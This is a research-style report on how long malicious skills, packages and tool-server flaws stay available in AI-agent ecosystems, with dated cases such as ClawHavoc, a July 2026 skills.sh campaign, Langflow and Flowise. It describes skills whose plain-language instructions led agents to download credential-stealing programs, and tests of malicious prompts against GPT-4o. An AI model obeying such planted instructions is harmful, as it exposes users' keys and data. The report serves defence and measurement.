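| 627 | Zhao and colleagues | Skills that a scanner flagged and reviewers then confirmed |
| 824 | Koi, 16 February | All skills found since the first audit began |
| 1,184 | Antiy | Packages in ClawHub's historical archive |

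Antiy's total of 1,184 is the highest, probably because Antiy counted each version of a skill separately. It attributes 677 packages to hightower6eu and 390 to a second account, sakaen736jih. Zhao and colleagues attribute about half as many skills to each account, 354 and 198. Antiy's own timeline for 31 January also gives 354 skills. If most of these skills had two versions in the archive, both counts are right. Using the lower figures for the two accounts reduces Antiy's total to 669, close to the 627 that Zhao and colleagues found.

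The other differences have simpler causes. Koi's second count is later than Antiy's and covers a registry about three times as large. The 76 cases are a minimum because the researchers did not have time to review everything their scanner had flagged. They also counted copies under new names separately. *OpenClaw Skill Marketplace Emerges as Active Malware Vector* (Gooding, 2026) reports that VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, examined 3,016 skills and found 314 malicious ones from a single publisher, probably hightower6eu again. VirusTotal published *From Automation to Infection* (2026) on 2 February, after the cleanup had begun.

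The choice of unit also affects the infection rate for ClawHub as a whole. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) found 187,423 items in the ClawHub archive on 31 May but only 67,478 current skills. Dividing the number of malicious packages in the archive by the number of current skills therefore gives a rate that is far too high.

Later authors sometimes overlook this distinction. Li and colleagues write that the campaign "compromised" at least 1,184 skills, which sounds as if attackers had broken into existing skills, but the attackers had uploaded their own. Antiy's count of 12 accounts is the most useful number for estimating durations, because skills that one account uploads on the same day usually disappear together.

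### ClawHub after the first wave

After ClawHavoc, ClawHub let users report skills, hid any skill that three users had reported, and began to scan new ones. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked at the registry from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the scanners had let through. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

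The security company JFrog publicly described one of them, omnicogg, in March, but people could still download it in mid-May. The time from disclosure to takedown was therefore at least six weeks, and up to ten if JFrog's report came out at the beginning of March. This is the clearest sign that the response period on ClawHub could also be long.

A campaign can continue for months even if a registry removes each of its malicious skills within days. The same research found that the server behind many of the first malicious skills was still active more than three months after it was exposed, and new skills were still sending victims to it.

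### One attacker on PyPI and skills.sh

In July 2026, one attacker targeted users of the AI tools Paperclip and Browser Use through both PyPI and skills.sh, a skill registry that the company Vercel runs. This gives a rare comparison between packages and skills, because the attacker, the month and the stolen data were the same. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the dates:

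| Date | PyPI | skills.sh and GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| 2 July | | The attacker copies Paperclip's code to a GitHub account with a similar name |
| 5 July | | The copied skills, still clean, show their first installs |
| 6 July | | Malicious code enters the copied repository, but not the skills |
| 11 July | | The attacker adds malicious setup instructions to the skills |
| 13 July | A first package appears; researchers spot it in under two hours | |
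| 20 July | A second package appears; researchers spot it within the hour | |
| 26 July | Last recorded downloads of both packages | |
| 1 August | | Zenity Labs notices the skills |
| 2 August | | Vercel and GitHub remove them |

The skills went undetected for 21 days, at least 250 times as long as either package, even though they were prominent in the registry. They were eighth on its list of trending skills on 11 July and were trending again later in the month.

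Vercel and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity Labs reporting them, so almost all of the delay came before the skills were detected. Much of that delay looks avoidable, because the first PyPI package sent its stolen data to the same domain from which the skills fetched their malicious program. Searching public skills for that domain on 13 July could have exposed them after two days.

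The comparison covers only one attacker, and The Next Web's *Malicious AI 'skills' turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* notes that Zenity sells security products for agents and was promoting a new scanning tool. The PyPI figures also end at discovery, not takedown. Downloads of both packages continued until 26 July, 13 days after the first package appeared. Researchers and mirrors may have been fetching copies, or the packages may have stayed available for longer than "under two hours" suggests. The contrast in how quickly someone noticed is still solid, because OSV's public records also show the discovery of the packages.

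### Why 1.7 million installs are not 1.7 million victims

By the time Zenity Labs found the skills, their install counters on skills.sh totaled more than 1.7 million. Zenity stresses that it doesn't know how many victims there were, and there are several reasons to think there were far fewer than that.

The total adds up the counters of several skills from one repository. On 11 July the leading skill showed 7,800 installs and the six skills together showed 46,600, almost exactly six times as many. Later, individual counters were at nearly 300,000 and the total was 1.7 million, again about six times as many. The counters evidently rose together, as they would if people usually installed all the skills at once. In that case, the 1.7 million total represents roughly 300,000 installations.

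As with LiteLLM's downloads, one person can account for several of those installations. The attacker may also have inflated the count to look trustworthy. One skill already showed 2,264 installs on 5 July, three days after the attacker created the repository, which is a lot for an unknown copy of someone else's project.

Some installs also date from before 11 July, while the text of the skills was still clean, and users who never updated those copies did not receive the malicious instructions. Users who did receive them did not necessarily have anything stolen, because the dangerous command was in a secondary document that the agent was supposed to open only when asked to install or start Paperclip. Zenity Labs therefore advises treating a machine as compromised if the malicious program ran on it, and investigating it otherwise.

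### A follow-up of 627 malicious skills

In the largest follow-up of malicious skills so far, Zhao and colleagues rechecked the ClawHub registry on 15 July for the 627 malicious skills in their 20 April snapshot. After those 86 days, only 23 were still identifiable.

If ClawHub had removed these skills at a constant rate, the number left would have halved at regular intervals. The length of that interval, the half-life, follows from the two counts:

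half-life = 86 × ln 2 / ln(627/23) ≈ 18 days

At a steady rate of removal, half of the skills would have been gone after 18 days and three quarters after 36, but the removals were almost certainly less evenly spread. Two publishers, hightower6eu and sakaen736jih, accounted for 552 of the 627 skills (88%), and all their skills had disappeared by July. A registry that bans an account can delete all its skills in a minute.

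The two counts were taken 86 days apart, so they cannot show when ClawHub banned the two accounts. The median time to removal was one day if it banned both on 21 April, and 85 days if it banned them on 14 July. The data fit both dates equally well, and the 18-day figure is one value between these two.

Leaving out the two publishers gives a better idea of what happens to other malicious skills. Of the remaining 75, 23 were still there in July, which implies a half-life of about 50 days:

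half-life = 86 × ln 2 / ln(75/23) ≈ 50 days

However, ClawHub had labelled 19 of the 23 as malicious and the other 4 as suspicious, and Unit 42 reports that ClawHub blocks downloads of skills it has flagged as malicious. If only the 4 suspicious skills could still be installed, the half-life falls to about 20 days. The data support no estimate more precise than 20 to 50 days, and even that range is based on 75 skills, 20 of them from a single account.

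Antiy reports that the account hightower6eu uploaded 354 skills on 31 January and that most malicious skills were gone from ClawHub by 5 February. Yet the April snapshot contains exactly 354 skills from that account. Either ClawHub left them up for another two and a half months, or the snapshot includes archived copies of skills that were already gone. The second is more likely, since Unit 42 also found that ClawHub had removed or flagged the skills from the early campaigns. If so, the 552 skills from the two large publishers disappeared before the observation began, and the 18-day figure does not describe anything that happened between April and July.

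The follow-up also starts from the 20 April snapshot rather than from each skill's upload. Even a reliable half-life would measure only how much longer skills lasted after that date, and a skill that was gone within hours of its upload had little chance of being in the snapshot.

### Tool servers

There are too few dated cases of malicious tool servers to give a typical duration. The best-documented one, postmark-mcp, was available for seven to nine days, much longer than LiteLLM's two and a half hours, although both were ordinary packages on large registries and Koi's software flagged the change to postmark-mcp automatically. So malicious components on npm or PyPI do not always disappear within hours.

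The scanners for npm and PyPI also cover the local tool servers published there. But outsiders can't inspect the code of remote servers, and no registry can delete it. There is no public data on how long malicious remote servers keep running.

### Why skills go unnoticed for longer

Set side by side, the dated cases look like this:

| Case | Upload to discovery | Discovery to takedown |
|---|---|---|
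| LiteLLM | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 12 min |
| telnyx | 1 h 45 min | 1 h 57 min |
| July attacker's PyPI packages | Under 2 hours | Unknown |
| postmark-mcp | Hours to about a week | About a week to hours |
| Main ClawHavoc wave | About 1 day | 2 to 4 days for most |
| July attacker's skills | 21 days | Under 12 hours |

One explanation is that fewer people are looking for malware. PyPI received 700 to 800 new projects a day in spring 2026, and its staff rely on outside researchers who scan uploads regularly and have a direct channel for reporting malware. As a result, a malicious package can be found within an hour, even if it has no users. ClawHub had no such arrangement when ClawHavoc began. Koi found the 341 malicious skills without any new technique, by being the first to look through the whole registry.

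Another reason is that skills can change without a new release. Each new version of a PyPI package is a separate upload, which gives scanners an occasion to check it. *Context Matters* (2026) explains that skills.sh downloads skills directly from GitHub instead of storing them. When the July attacker rewrote the setup instructions, the listing, its name and its install count stayed the same. A scanner that had checked the skills on 5 July would have found nothing, and there was no new release to prompt a second check. The LiteLLM attack suggests that the lack of a new release delays detection more than a clean history does. LiteLLM had been harmless for years, yet its malicious release was reported in little over an hour.

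The same arrangement lets an attacker take over a listing without contacting the registry. If a skill's author gives up a GitHub username, someone else can register it and put new content at the old address. *Context Matters* found that 121 skills on two registries, skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, pointed to seven repositories that could be taken over this way.

The third possible explanation is the form of the attack. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 98,380 skills from two other registries in January 2026 and confirmed 157 as malicious. Of the 632 harmful elements found in these skills, 84.2% were in the plain-language instructions and 8.5% in program code. Antiy admits that its antivirus software had tended to treat ordinary text as harmless and skip it.

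Language can't be the whole explanation, though. The July attacker also put a malicious loader into the copied Paperclip repository on 6 July. It was ordinary program code, and it stayed on GitHub for almost four weeks. Someone noticed the same attacker's code on PyPI in less than two hours. The GitHub program was harder to recognise because it downloaded its harmful part later, but the contrast still suggests that how long malicious code stays available depends heavily on where it is and who routinely checks there.

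Some of the gap may come from how cases become known. Scanners catch packages early and record the time to the minute, while packages that nobody has noticed don't appear in the statistics. Long-running skill campaigns tend to come to light when a company searches a registry that few others have examined, and a long delay is more newsworthy. Liu and colleagues, for instance, write of a "three-month undetected window" before they reported their 157 skills. But the skill format was only three months old at the time of their study, so that is the longest any of the skills could have been available, and most were probably newer.

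The July case shows that a large gap is possible but doesn't establish its usual size. ClawHavoc was discovered within about a day of its main wave, and a registry with regular scanning and a good reporting channel might do as well with skills as PyPI does with packages. Until one does, two weeks without a complaint is weaker evidence of safety for a skill than for a package, because fewer people are likely to have checked the skill.

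## How long accidental flaws last, from their introduction to the last update

Users reported LiteLLM's malicious releases within an hour and a half, but an accidental flaw is much harder to notice. A tool server that passes unchecked text to a command line works normally with ordinary text, so the flaw can remain for years until a researcher or an attacker tries something else. The best measurements of how long such flaws last come from software much older than agents.

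### Flaw lifetimes in eleven older projects

Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated how long 5,436 flaws had stayed in the code of eleven open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Chromium. If nobody had traced a flaw's origin by hand, they estimated its date by averaging the dates of earlier changes to the code around the repair, giving more weight to a change if several lines traced back to it.

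Estimated lifetimes depend heavily on the rule for choosing the start date. An older method used the most recent of those earlier changes. For flaws with a known origin, it underestimated lifetimes by 347 days on average, while the weighted average overestimated them by 117 days. The true mean for those flaws was 1,248 days, so the weighted average may overstate lifetimes by about a tenth.

| Project | Mean lifetime (days) | Median lifetime (days) |
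|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 758 | 585 |
| Firefox | 1,339 | 1,082 |
| Linux kernel | 1,733 | 1,364 |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 2,602 | 2,509 |
| Tcpdump, a network analysis tool | 3,169 | 3,236 |
| All flaws in the eleven projects | 1,501 | 1,078 |

On average, a flaw stayed in the code for a little over four years. This period ends when a developer changes the code, so it includes the time needed to write the repair but not the time until users install it. Since repairs tend to take weeks or months, flaws probably went undetected for most of the four years.

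Flaws in Tcpdump lasted four times as long as flaws in Chromium. Over the whole dataset, memory errors lasted longer than failures to check input (1,634 days against 1,354), but this reflects the different mix of flaws in each project. Within Linux, Chromium or Firefox taken separately, the differences between types were not statistically significant. Flaws tend to last longer in older code, so the age of the code is a better guide than the type of flaw to how long a flaw will last.

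Fuzzing, an automated search that feeds a program masses of generated inputs until something breaks, did not visibly shorten these lifetimes. It became common in open-source projects around 2016. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected lifetimes to rise at first, as fuzzers found old flaws, and then to fall as they caught new ones early. The Linux data up to 2020 show neither change. Two of the longest-lived flaws, each about 5,000 days old, were in the kernel's USB drivers, and fuzzing found them only after people had been fuzzing those drivers for years. The data may miss some of the benefit, because many flaws that fuzzers catch never receive a CVE number.

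The same reasoning applies to people who now search old tool servers with language models. The first flaws they find should include many old ones, which would raise the average recorded lifetime even as the software gets safer.

### What two years of MCP can show

By early December 2026, MCP had been public for about 740 days, so a flaw introduced into a tool server after the protocol's release can't have a longer recorded lifetime than that. Half of the flaws in the older projects lasted more than 1,078 days.

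The truncation formula for a one-year-old ecosystem also works for this longer period. If flaws in tool servers are exactly as hard to find as flaws in the older projects, with a true mean of 1,501 days, the share found so far would be

1 − (1 − e^(−740/1501)) / (740/1501) ≈ 0.21

and the flaws in that 21% would have an average lifetime of about 227 days. A survey of tool servers would report seven and a half months for flaws that really last four years. The bias is probably even larger, because most tool servers are younger than the protocol.

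It is unclear whether four years is the right guess for tool servers. It could be too long, because their code is usually much smaller than a browser's and many of their flaws are of a kind that scanners can look for. Shi and colleagues found that in about half of the publicly reported flaws, the server puts text it has received into a system command without checking it. But a small server may have one author and no other reader, so even a flaw that any competent reviewer would spot in an afternoon can last for years.

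### Fifty-three reported flaws in tool servers

The response period is easier to measure because its start and end are both on public record. Of the 53 flaws that Shi and colleagues collected, 35 came from NVD and 18 from public issue reports in 100 popular GitHub projects. The average repair time rises from 37.3 days to about 64 when the 12 flaws that were still open are included, assuming the published averages cover all the repaired and all the open cases.

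Even that is generous, because 4 of the 41 repairs did not work. If those four flaws count as open, the same 2,637 days of exposure contain only 37 successful repairs:

2,637 / 37 ≈ 71 days

This is a minimum, since the four flaws remained exploitable after the failed repairs and those extra days are not in the total.

A flaw in the Markdownify server was only partly fixed. The server fetches a web page and converts it to Markdown, a simple text format. At first it accepted any address, so an attacker who could influence the agent's request could make the server open pages on its own internal network. A contributor added a check that refuses private addresses. A user then pointed out that the check was minimal and that every way around the check in an upstream project worked here too. Such a flaw has a recorded fix date, so a study based only on dates would count it as closed.

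Only 3 of the 53 reports went without a response, although slow repairs are often blamed on maintainers who don't answer. In 9 of the 12 open cases, the maintainer had replied but the flaw remained. Writing the repair seems to be harder than getting a reply. The average repair changed 204 lines of code across three files, but a few large rewrites could account for much of that average.

The study measures response time from the first public report, so it leaves out any weeks in which only the researcher and the maintainer knew about a flaw. The public part of the response period is more worrying for users, because attackers can read the report too. The sample also leans towards popular projects, and flaws in obscure servers may take longer to fix.

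Shi and colleagues also tested a stopgap for servers that nobody has repaired. Without changing the code, they added warnings to the descriptions that tell the model what each tool does. They also made the model reconsider each call before carrying it out. In tests with 792 malicious prompts and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, attacks succeeded in 64% of cases without protection and in a single case with both measures. Reconsidering the call alone reduced the rate to 3%. The tests measured only successful attacks, so they don't show how many legitimate requests the model would refuse. The method also protects only against attacks that pass through the model, not against requests that an attacker sends directly to a server on the internet.

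### Servers that disappear

*Exposed by Design* tested 414 MCP servers that anyone could reach over the internet in July 2026 and found 68 flaws that the researcher confirmed by hand. One server, lectorium-corpus-mcp, lets agents search a collection of documents. It inserted the search text straight into a database query, so a specially written search returned far more than it should have. The maintainer has since released a patch.

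Repair times for the whole set are not yet available because 49 of the 68 flaws were still under embargo when the study came out. Early impressions are mixed. Some maintainers had a patch ready within a day, others did not answer for weeks, and still others had abandoned their code while the server kept running.

Of 464 servers in the study that responded on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) no longer did three days later. Going offline ends the exposure at that address, at least for a while, but it doesn't mean that anyone fixed the flaw. The operator can start the same code at a new address the next day. A study of durations should therefore treat the end date of a vanished server's flaw as unknown. The paper's introduction describes nine dangerous servers that vanished as "remediated or decommissioned", but its results section correctly warns that disappearance cannot confirm a repair.

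Some of the 193 servers may not have disappeared. The scan of 18 July confirmed 140 servers, the next one 464 and the last one 296. Between the first two scans, the number of confirmed servers more than tripled, although the list of candidate addresses grew by only 13%. New launches can hardly explain such a jump in three days, so the result of a scan probably depends a good deal on which servers happen to answer that day. If 41.6% of servers really vanished every three days, only about 2 of the 464 would be left after a month. More likely, some are trial installations that people switch on and off, and others stay up for a long time.

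The dangerous servers seem to belong to the second group. Of the 41 servers rated critical on 21 July, 9 (22%) were gone three days later, compared with 43% of the others. A gap that large would be unusual by chance if the servers were independent, but they may not be, because one operator can run several. The rating relied partly on tools whose names suggest that they run system commands. *Exposed by Design* plausibly suggests that critical servers last longer because people use them for real work and not just for experiments. High turnover among servers as a whole therefore doesn't show that the worst exposures end quickly.

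### Langflow: attacks before there was a fix

Langflow is an open-source program for building agents by connecting boxes on a screen. Agents run on it rather than use it as a component, but few flaws in agent software have dates as precise as the one described here. Langflow users can publish a workflow so that anyone can run it without logging in. In March 2026, it became known that the web address for these public workflows also accepted workflow definitions from visitors, and that the server ran any Python code in those definitions. A visitor could take control of the server process with a single web request.

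| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 February 2026 | A researcher reports the flaw |
| 17 March, 20:05 | The advisory appears on GitHub |
| 18 March, 16:04 | First attempt against a decoy server |
| 18 March, 20:55 | An attacker starts to copy keys and passwords from a decoy |
| 26 March | The latest official version is still vulnerable |

The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw* (2026) gives the date of the report, and OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026) confirms the time of publication. The attack times come from Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026). The security company put vulnerable copies of Langflow on the internet as decoys and recorded every request. The first attempt came 19 hours and 59 minutes after the advisory. Nobody had published a working exploit on GitHub by then, but the advisory gave attackers enough information by naming the vulnerable address and explaining how the code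 got in.

Sysdig set up its decoys only after the advisory was out, so it could not record any attack made before the decoys were running. The first attacker therefore needed at most 20 hours. The earliest requests were fairly harmless. They ran a command that shows which user account the server is running under and reported the answer, which a curious researcher might also have done. When SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026) raised this possibility, Sysdig answered that attackers had gone on to download more malicious programs, which ruled it out. That argument fits the attackers who arrived from about the twenty-first hour, but not necessarily the earlier scans. The first clear theft began just under 25 hours after the advisory.

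Sysdig logged attacks from only six internet addresses in 48 hours. Four sent identical requests and the other two sent stolen data to the same server, so the attacks may have come from no more than two groups. Decoys show how fast attackers move, but not how many real Langflow users lost data.

Updating promptly would not have helped those users. The release notes for version 1.8.2 mentioned a fix for the flaw, and both NVD and GitHub's database listed that version as safe. Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, could not find the fix in the code, so they ran the public exploit against 1.8.2, and it worked. Langflow's own advisory named 1.9.0 as the first safe version. By 26 March, four weeks after the report and nine days after the advisory, SC Media had urged its readers to install 1.9.0, but Langflow had not officially released it.

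The first attacks therefore came during the response period, before the residual period had begun. Langflow's users could block the vulnerable address, take the program off the internet or switch to a development build, which Engelberg and Ouzan had tested and found safe.

The databases were slow to reflect this. OSV's *CVE-2026-33017*, another record of the same flaw, links to release 1.8.2 as a fix, although its text gives 1.9.0 as the fixed version. A researcher who took the end date from that link would underestimate the response period and wrongly count everyone on 1.8.2 as protected.

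Rapid7's *CVE-2026-13448* describes a further flaw at this web address, in versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.1. Langflow kept a list of building blocks that strangers could not use in a public workflow, but the list omitted several that can run code. The databases list two flaws with separate fixes, but for anyone who had a public Langflow server throughout, strangers could run code on the machine for one long period that continued after installing 1.9.0.

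### Flowise: attacks half a year after the fix

In Flowise, another open-source program for building agents, the fix came before the first known attacks. A flaw in the part that connects an agent to an MCP server of the user's choice let attackers run JavaScript code. SecurityWeek reports that version 3.0.6 fixed it in September 2025. The first known attacks came in April 2026. Security Affairs' *Attackers exploit critical Flowise flaw CVE-2025-59528 for remote code execution* quotes the announcement by Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck, a company that also uses decoys to detect attacks. All the activity at that point came from one address on the Starlink satellite network.

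Users had more than six months to install the fix before VulnCheck saw anyone exploit the flaw, although earlier attacks may have missed VulnCheck's decoys. VulnCheck counted 12,000 to 15,000 copies of Flowise on the public internet, but it is unclear how many still ran a vulnerable version, so the count is little help in estimating the length of the residual period.

Sysdig puts the median time organisations take to install a patch at about 20 days. By a rough estimate, if they update at a constant rate, only 3% have done so after 20 hours, so even a working fix for Langflow released on the day of the advisory would have come too late for nearly everybody. After six months, 99.8% would have updated, leaving fewer than 30 vulnerable copies of Flowise among 15,000.

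The second result is surely too optimistic, because some installations go without updates for a very long time. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) examined five products that isolate AI-written code from the rest of a machine and found that they took from zero to more than 471 days to adopt new versions of their underlying software. An attacker who arrives half a year late, as in the Flowise case, relies on the minority of installations that update slowly.

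### What a mean of minus seven days says

Security companies summarise such cases as a time-to-exploit, the number of days from the advisory or the patch to the first known attack. Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins, estimates a mean of minus seven days. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, takes this to mean that attacks "routinely" begin before a patch is out.

For a single flaw, a negative value means the attack came before the patch. Langflow's value is minus eight days or lower, since attacks began on 18 March and there was still no working patched version on 26 March. Flowise's value is between plus 180 and plus 240 days. The average of the two is about plus 100 days, which is far from both values.

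A negative mean does not imply that most flaws have a negative value. Suppose that attackers exploit nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth flaw 115 days before it:

(9 × 5 − 115) / 10 = −7 days

The mean matches Mandiant's, yet anyone who updated within four days would have been safe from nine of the ten attacks. Kutscher's "routinely" may well be correct, but confirming it would require the median or the whole distribution. The announcement gives neither, and it doesn't explain the method behind the estimate.

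The mean also covers only flaws that someone has attacked, because other flaws have no time-to-exploit. It therefore doesn't show that attackers reach the average flaw a week before the patch. Kutscher discusses the figure in connection with espionage groups that attack routers and other network devices. Those groups invest heavily in finding unknown flaws in equipment that is hard to monitor, and a small tool server may not attract the same effort.

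Sysdig cites a larger drop from the Zero Day Clock project, where the median time to a first attack fell from 771 days in 2018 to hours in 2024. Part of that drop could come from the shorter time in which recent flaws have been observed. If the project sorts flaws by year of disclosure, a flaw from 2018 has had eight years to attract a first attack, while one from 2024 has had only two. But this alone would not bring the median down to hours, because if attackers were still as slow as in 2018, the median for flaws exploited within two years would be many months. Attackers have therefore become faster, though perhaps by less than the drop in the median.

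For users, the share of attacks that happen before the fix is released matters more than any average, because faster updating can only prevent attacks that come after it. Keeping a server off the public internet or giving it fewer privileges helps against the earlier attacks, since both work even when nobody knows about the flaw.

### How often a flawed dependency has an effect

Most of the known flaws on a machine that runs agents are in the packages the tool servers depend on, not in the tool servers themselves. A scanner can list hundreds of these flaws. If most of them can't have any effect while the agent is working, how long they stay on the machine matters little.

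In *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems*, Ji, Wei and colleagues (2026) took 52 cases of known flaws in 49 open-source projects and had an agent carry out a complete task in each. They built every input and environment to meet the conditions for the flaw, and it had a security effect in 51 cases. This doesn't measure how often such flaws take effect in ordinary use, but it shows that going through an agent rarely stops a flaw from working when those conditions are met.

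It also shows that in 32 of the 51 cases, the effect was still recognisable in what the model received, for instance as the contents of a file that the tool should not have opened. In 15 cases, the effect entered the path by which a tool returns its result, but the host application removed it before it reached the model. In the other 4, it never left the underlying software. A secret that reaches the model may also stay in the saved conversation, where updating the package does not delete it.

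In a further test, closer to ordinary use, Ji and colleagues installed five agent programs, including Goose and OpenCode, in an open-source system for automated research and scanned all the packages that came with them. For each flaw that normal functions could reach, they wrote a task consistent with the program's documentation, then ran the task with the vulnerable version and with the fixed one.

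| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Installed package entries | 5,941 |
| Package versions with known flaws | 117 |
| Different flaws in those versions | 303 |
| Cases in which normal functions reach the flaw | 25 |
| Cases with a security effect | 9 |
| Different flaws behind those 9 cases | 5 |

Five of the 303 flaws, or 1.7%, had an effect. Dividing the 9 cases by 303 would overstate this share, because a flaw that appears in three programs counts as three cases.

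That share could also be well below 1.7% in everyday work and well above it under attack. One of the five flaws, for example, lets mobile-mcp, a tool server that controls phones, save a screenshot outside its permitted folder. The test triggered it with the file name "../escape.png", which few people would enter by accident. An attacker would use such a name deliberately and would also try things the manual doesn't describe. In some of the 16 cases without a confirmed effect, the evidence was too thin to tell whether there was one.

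Another of the five flaws is in Requests, a widely used Python library for fetching web pages. Under certain conditions, version 2.32.3 picks the wrong stored login and sends it to another server. When OpenCode was asked only to summarize the latest incident in a support system, the library sent the login details to a server that the researchers controlled, and the details then ended up in the model's input. Version 2.32.4 fixes the flaw, which has a 2024 CVE number, but the vulnerable library still caused effects in three of the five programs in this 2026 study. Someone who installs such a program for the first time can therefore already be in the residual period of a library they don't know about.

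Picking out the five flaws that mattered took far more work than the scan that found all 303. Checking whether the program can reach the flawed code takes less work, but it also flags many flaws that have no effect. In a separate set of 50 cases, this check flagged 44, and only 28 of those had an effect. For most operators, installing the available updates will take less work than finding out which ones they could skip.

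## Waiting before installing a new version

Installing updates quickly removes accidental flaws sooner, but it also brings in malicious releases before anyone has noticed them. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) reports that half of the organisations it covers had used at least one package within a day of its release. A cooldown makes the installer ignore a new version until it has been public for a set time, often three or seven days, to give the registry time to remove any malicious release.

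### What happens during a cooldown

*Minimum Release Age* describes how the rule works in Renovate, a program that proposes updates for the packages a project uses. Renovate gets each new version's publication time from the registry rather than from a date inside the package, which an attacker could falsify. It lists the version as pending until it is old enough, then opens a pull request, a proposed change that a developer can accept. Since Renovate 42, versions without a publication time also stay pending.

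The cooldown runs separately for each version. With a cooldown of one hour, a version published at 00:10 becomes eligible at 01:10, even if another release comes out at that moment. If each release restarted the cooldown, a package with releases always less than an hour apart would never be updated.

Package managers, the programs that download and install packages, can apply the same rule. *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (Dreizler, 2026) gives the example of a project that accepts any version of LiteLLM from 1.80 up to, but not including, 2. Version 1.80.6 is three weeks old and safe, while 1.80.8 came out yesterday and is malicious. Without a cooldown, the Python package manager uv installs 1.80.8, but a seven-day cooldown makes it install 1.80.6.

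A project that uses Renovate should set the cooldown in both Renovate and the package manager. Renovate checks only the packages that the project names itself, and the package manager may install others that those packages need.

### Pinned versions and lock files

A pin allows exactly one version of a package, whereas a range lets the package manager choose the newest version within limits. A lock file records the exact version of every package in a project, including indirect dependencies, which are the packages that other packages require. The cooldown has no effect when a project installs from its lock file, because no new versions arrive. It applies when someone adds a package, updates the lock file or installs without one.

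A cooldown doesn't remove a bad version that is already in the lock file. If the lock file contains a version newer than the cooldown allows, npm stops with an error, and Renovate tries again without the cooldown. The cooldown takes full effect only after Renovate has rebuilt the lock file from scratch.

Pinning only the packages that a project names directly does little to reduce the risk of a malicious update. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) simulated what npm would have installed for 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 other projects on GitHub on five dates between September 2022 and September 2023. It then repeated the simulation with every direct dependency pinned. It measured the risk of a malicious update by counting floating dependencies, the places where npm would accept a new version automatically.

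| Average per project | Original | Direct dependencies pinned |
|---|---|---|
| Floating dependencies | 432.4 | 427.8 |
| Dependencies with known flaws | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Outdated direct dependencies | 6.0 | 8.8 |

Pinning removed about 1% of the floating dependencies and left projects with 27% more flawed ones. The effect also depends on the number of packages in the project, *n*. The fitted model gives the change in the logarithm of the number of floating dependencies as

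−0.519 + 0.084 × ln(n)

This means about 23% fewer floating dependencies for a project with 20 packages and about 13% more for one with 2,000. The effect changes from a decrease to an increase at 498 packages, and 26% of the GitHub projects were at least that large.

Pinning can increase a project's exposure to malicious releases. Where possible, npm installs a single copy of each library for all the packages that need it. But if a project pins a library to version 1.2.0 and another package needs at least 1.3, npm installs two copies. The second copy can bring in more dependencies, and an attacker could publish a malicious version of one of them within the range it accepts.

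The simulation counts opportunities for attack rather than actual attacks, and it assumes that nobody updates a pinned version by hand all year. The increase for large projects wouldn't appear with package managers that allow only one version of each library. The title refers only to pinning direct dependencies. He and colleagues recommend lock files for applications, and 44% of the GitHub projects had one in their repository.

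Packages can't pass their lock files on to the people who install them. Entering an exact version of a tool server in an agent's settings therefore pins only that package, and its dependencies can still change with the next fresh installation. A cooldown in the package manager can apply to those dependencies too.

He and colleagues also simulated a collective defence, in which the maintainers of 100 carefully chosen packages pin all their dependencies and review every update. This reduced the average reach of an attack on one of the 1,000 most influential packages by 30%. If npm let the 100 packages pass their pinned versions on to users, the reduction would be 76%. Both figures are optimistic, because the simulated reviewers catch every malicious update and approve every good one immediately.

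Robinson and colleagues recommend version ranges over pinned versions because ranges let fixes arrive automatically. A range with a cooldown keeps most of that benefit but delays fixes by a few days.

### Woodruff's ten attacks

William Woodruff made the best-known case for cooldowns in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (November 2025). He looked at ten attacks and found that eight had a window of opportunity of less than a week. A 14-day cooldown would have prevented all but one of the ten. The exception was a backdoor in the compression library xz, which took five weeks to discover, according to *on dependency cooldowns* (2025), a critical reply to Woodruff.

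Woodruff calls his sample very small. Even if he had drawn the ten attacks at random, a result of 8 out of 10 would be compatible with a true share anywhere between 44% and 97%. The ten attacks are also well-known incidents, mostly hijacked releases of popular software, and Willison (2025) quotes Woodruff as claiming only that cooldowns stop most attacks of this visible, large-scale kind. Many people watch popular packages, so attacks on them probably come to light sooner than average, and the list can't include attacks that nobody has discovered.

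Dreizler's list from June 2026 looks similar, with eight of ten attacks lasting less than a week. At least four of the ten are also on Woodruff's list, so it is only partly new evidence. The newer attacks were very short. One on a group of packages called TanStack lasted 30 minutes, and one on axios, a package with over 100 million downloads a week, lasted 3 hours. Both lists support a cooldown for popular packages, but neither covers skills or little-used tool servers.

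### How long to wait

A cooldown keeps out a malicious version only if it lasts longer than other people need to find and remove it:

cooldown > undetected period + response period

Applied to the cases with known dates, a seven-day cooldown gives these results:

| Case | Available for | With a seven-day cooldown |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | 2.5 hours | Blocked |
| axios | About 3 hours | Blocked |
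| Main ClawHavoc wave | 3 to 5 days for most skills | Mostly blocked |
| postmark-mcp | 7 to 9 days | Installable for up to 2 days |
| July attacker's skills | 22 days | Installable for 15 days |

Waiting 12 hours would have been enough for LiteLLM and axios. The July skills would have required a wait of more than three weeks, and a user who waited that long for every skill would also get every fix more than three weeks late.

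Even a cooldown shorter than the attack lowers the risk for people who update occasionally. Someone who updated once at a random time in a 30-day month had a 22 in 30 chance (73%) of updating while the July skills were malicious. A seven-day cooldown reduces that chance to 15 in 30 (50%). For an attack as short as the one on LiteLLM, updating less often greatly reduces the risk even without a cooldown. A daily update had about a 10% chance of falling within the two and a half hours of the attack, compared with about 0.3% for a monthly update.

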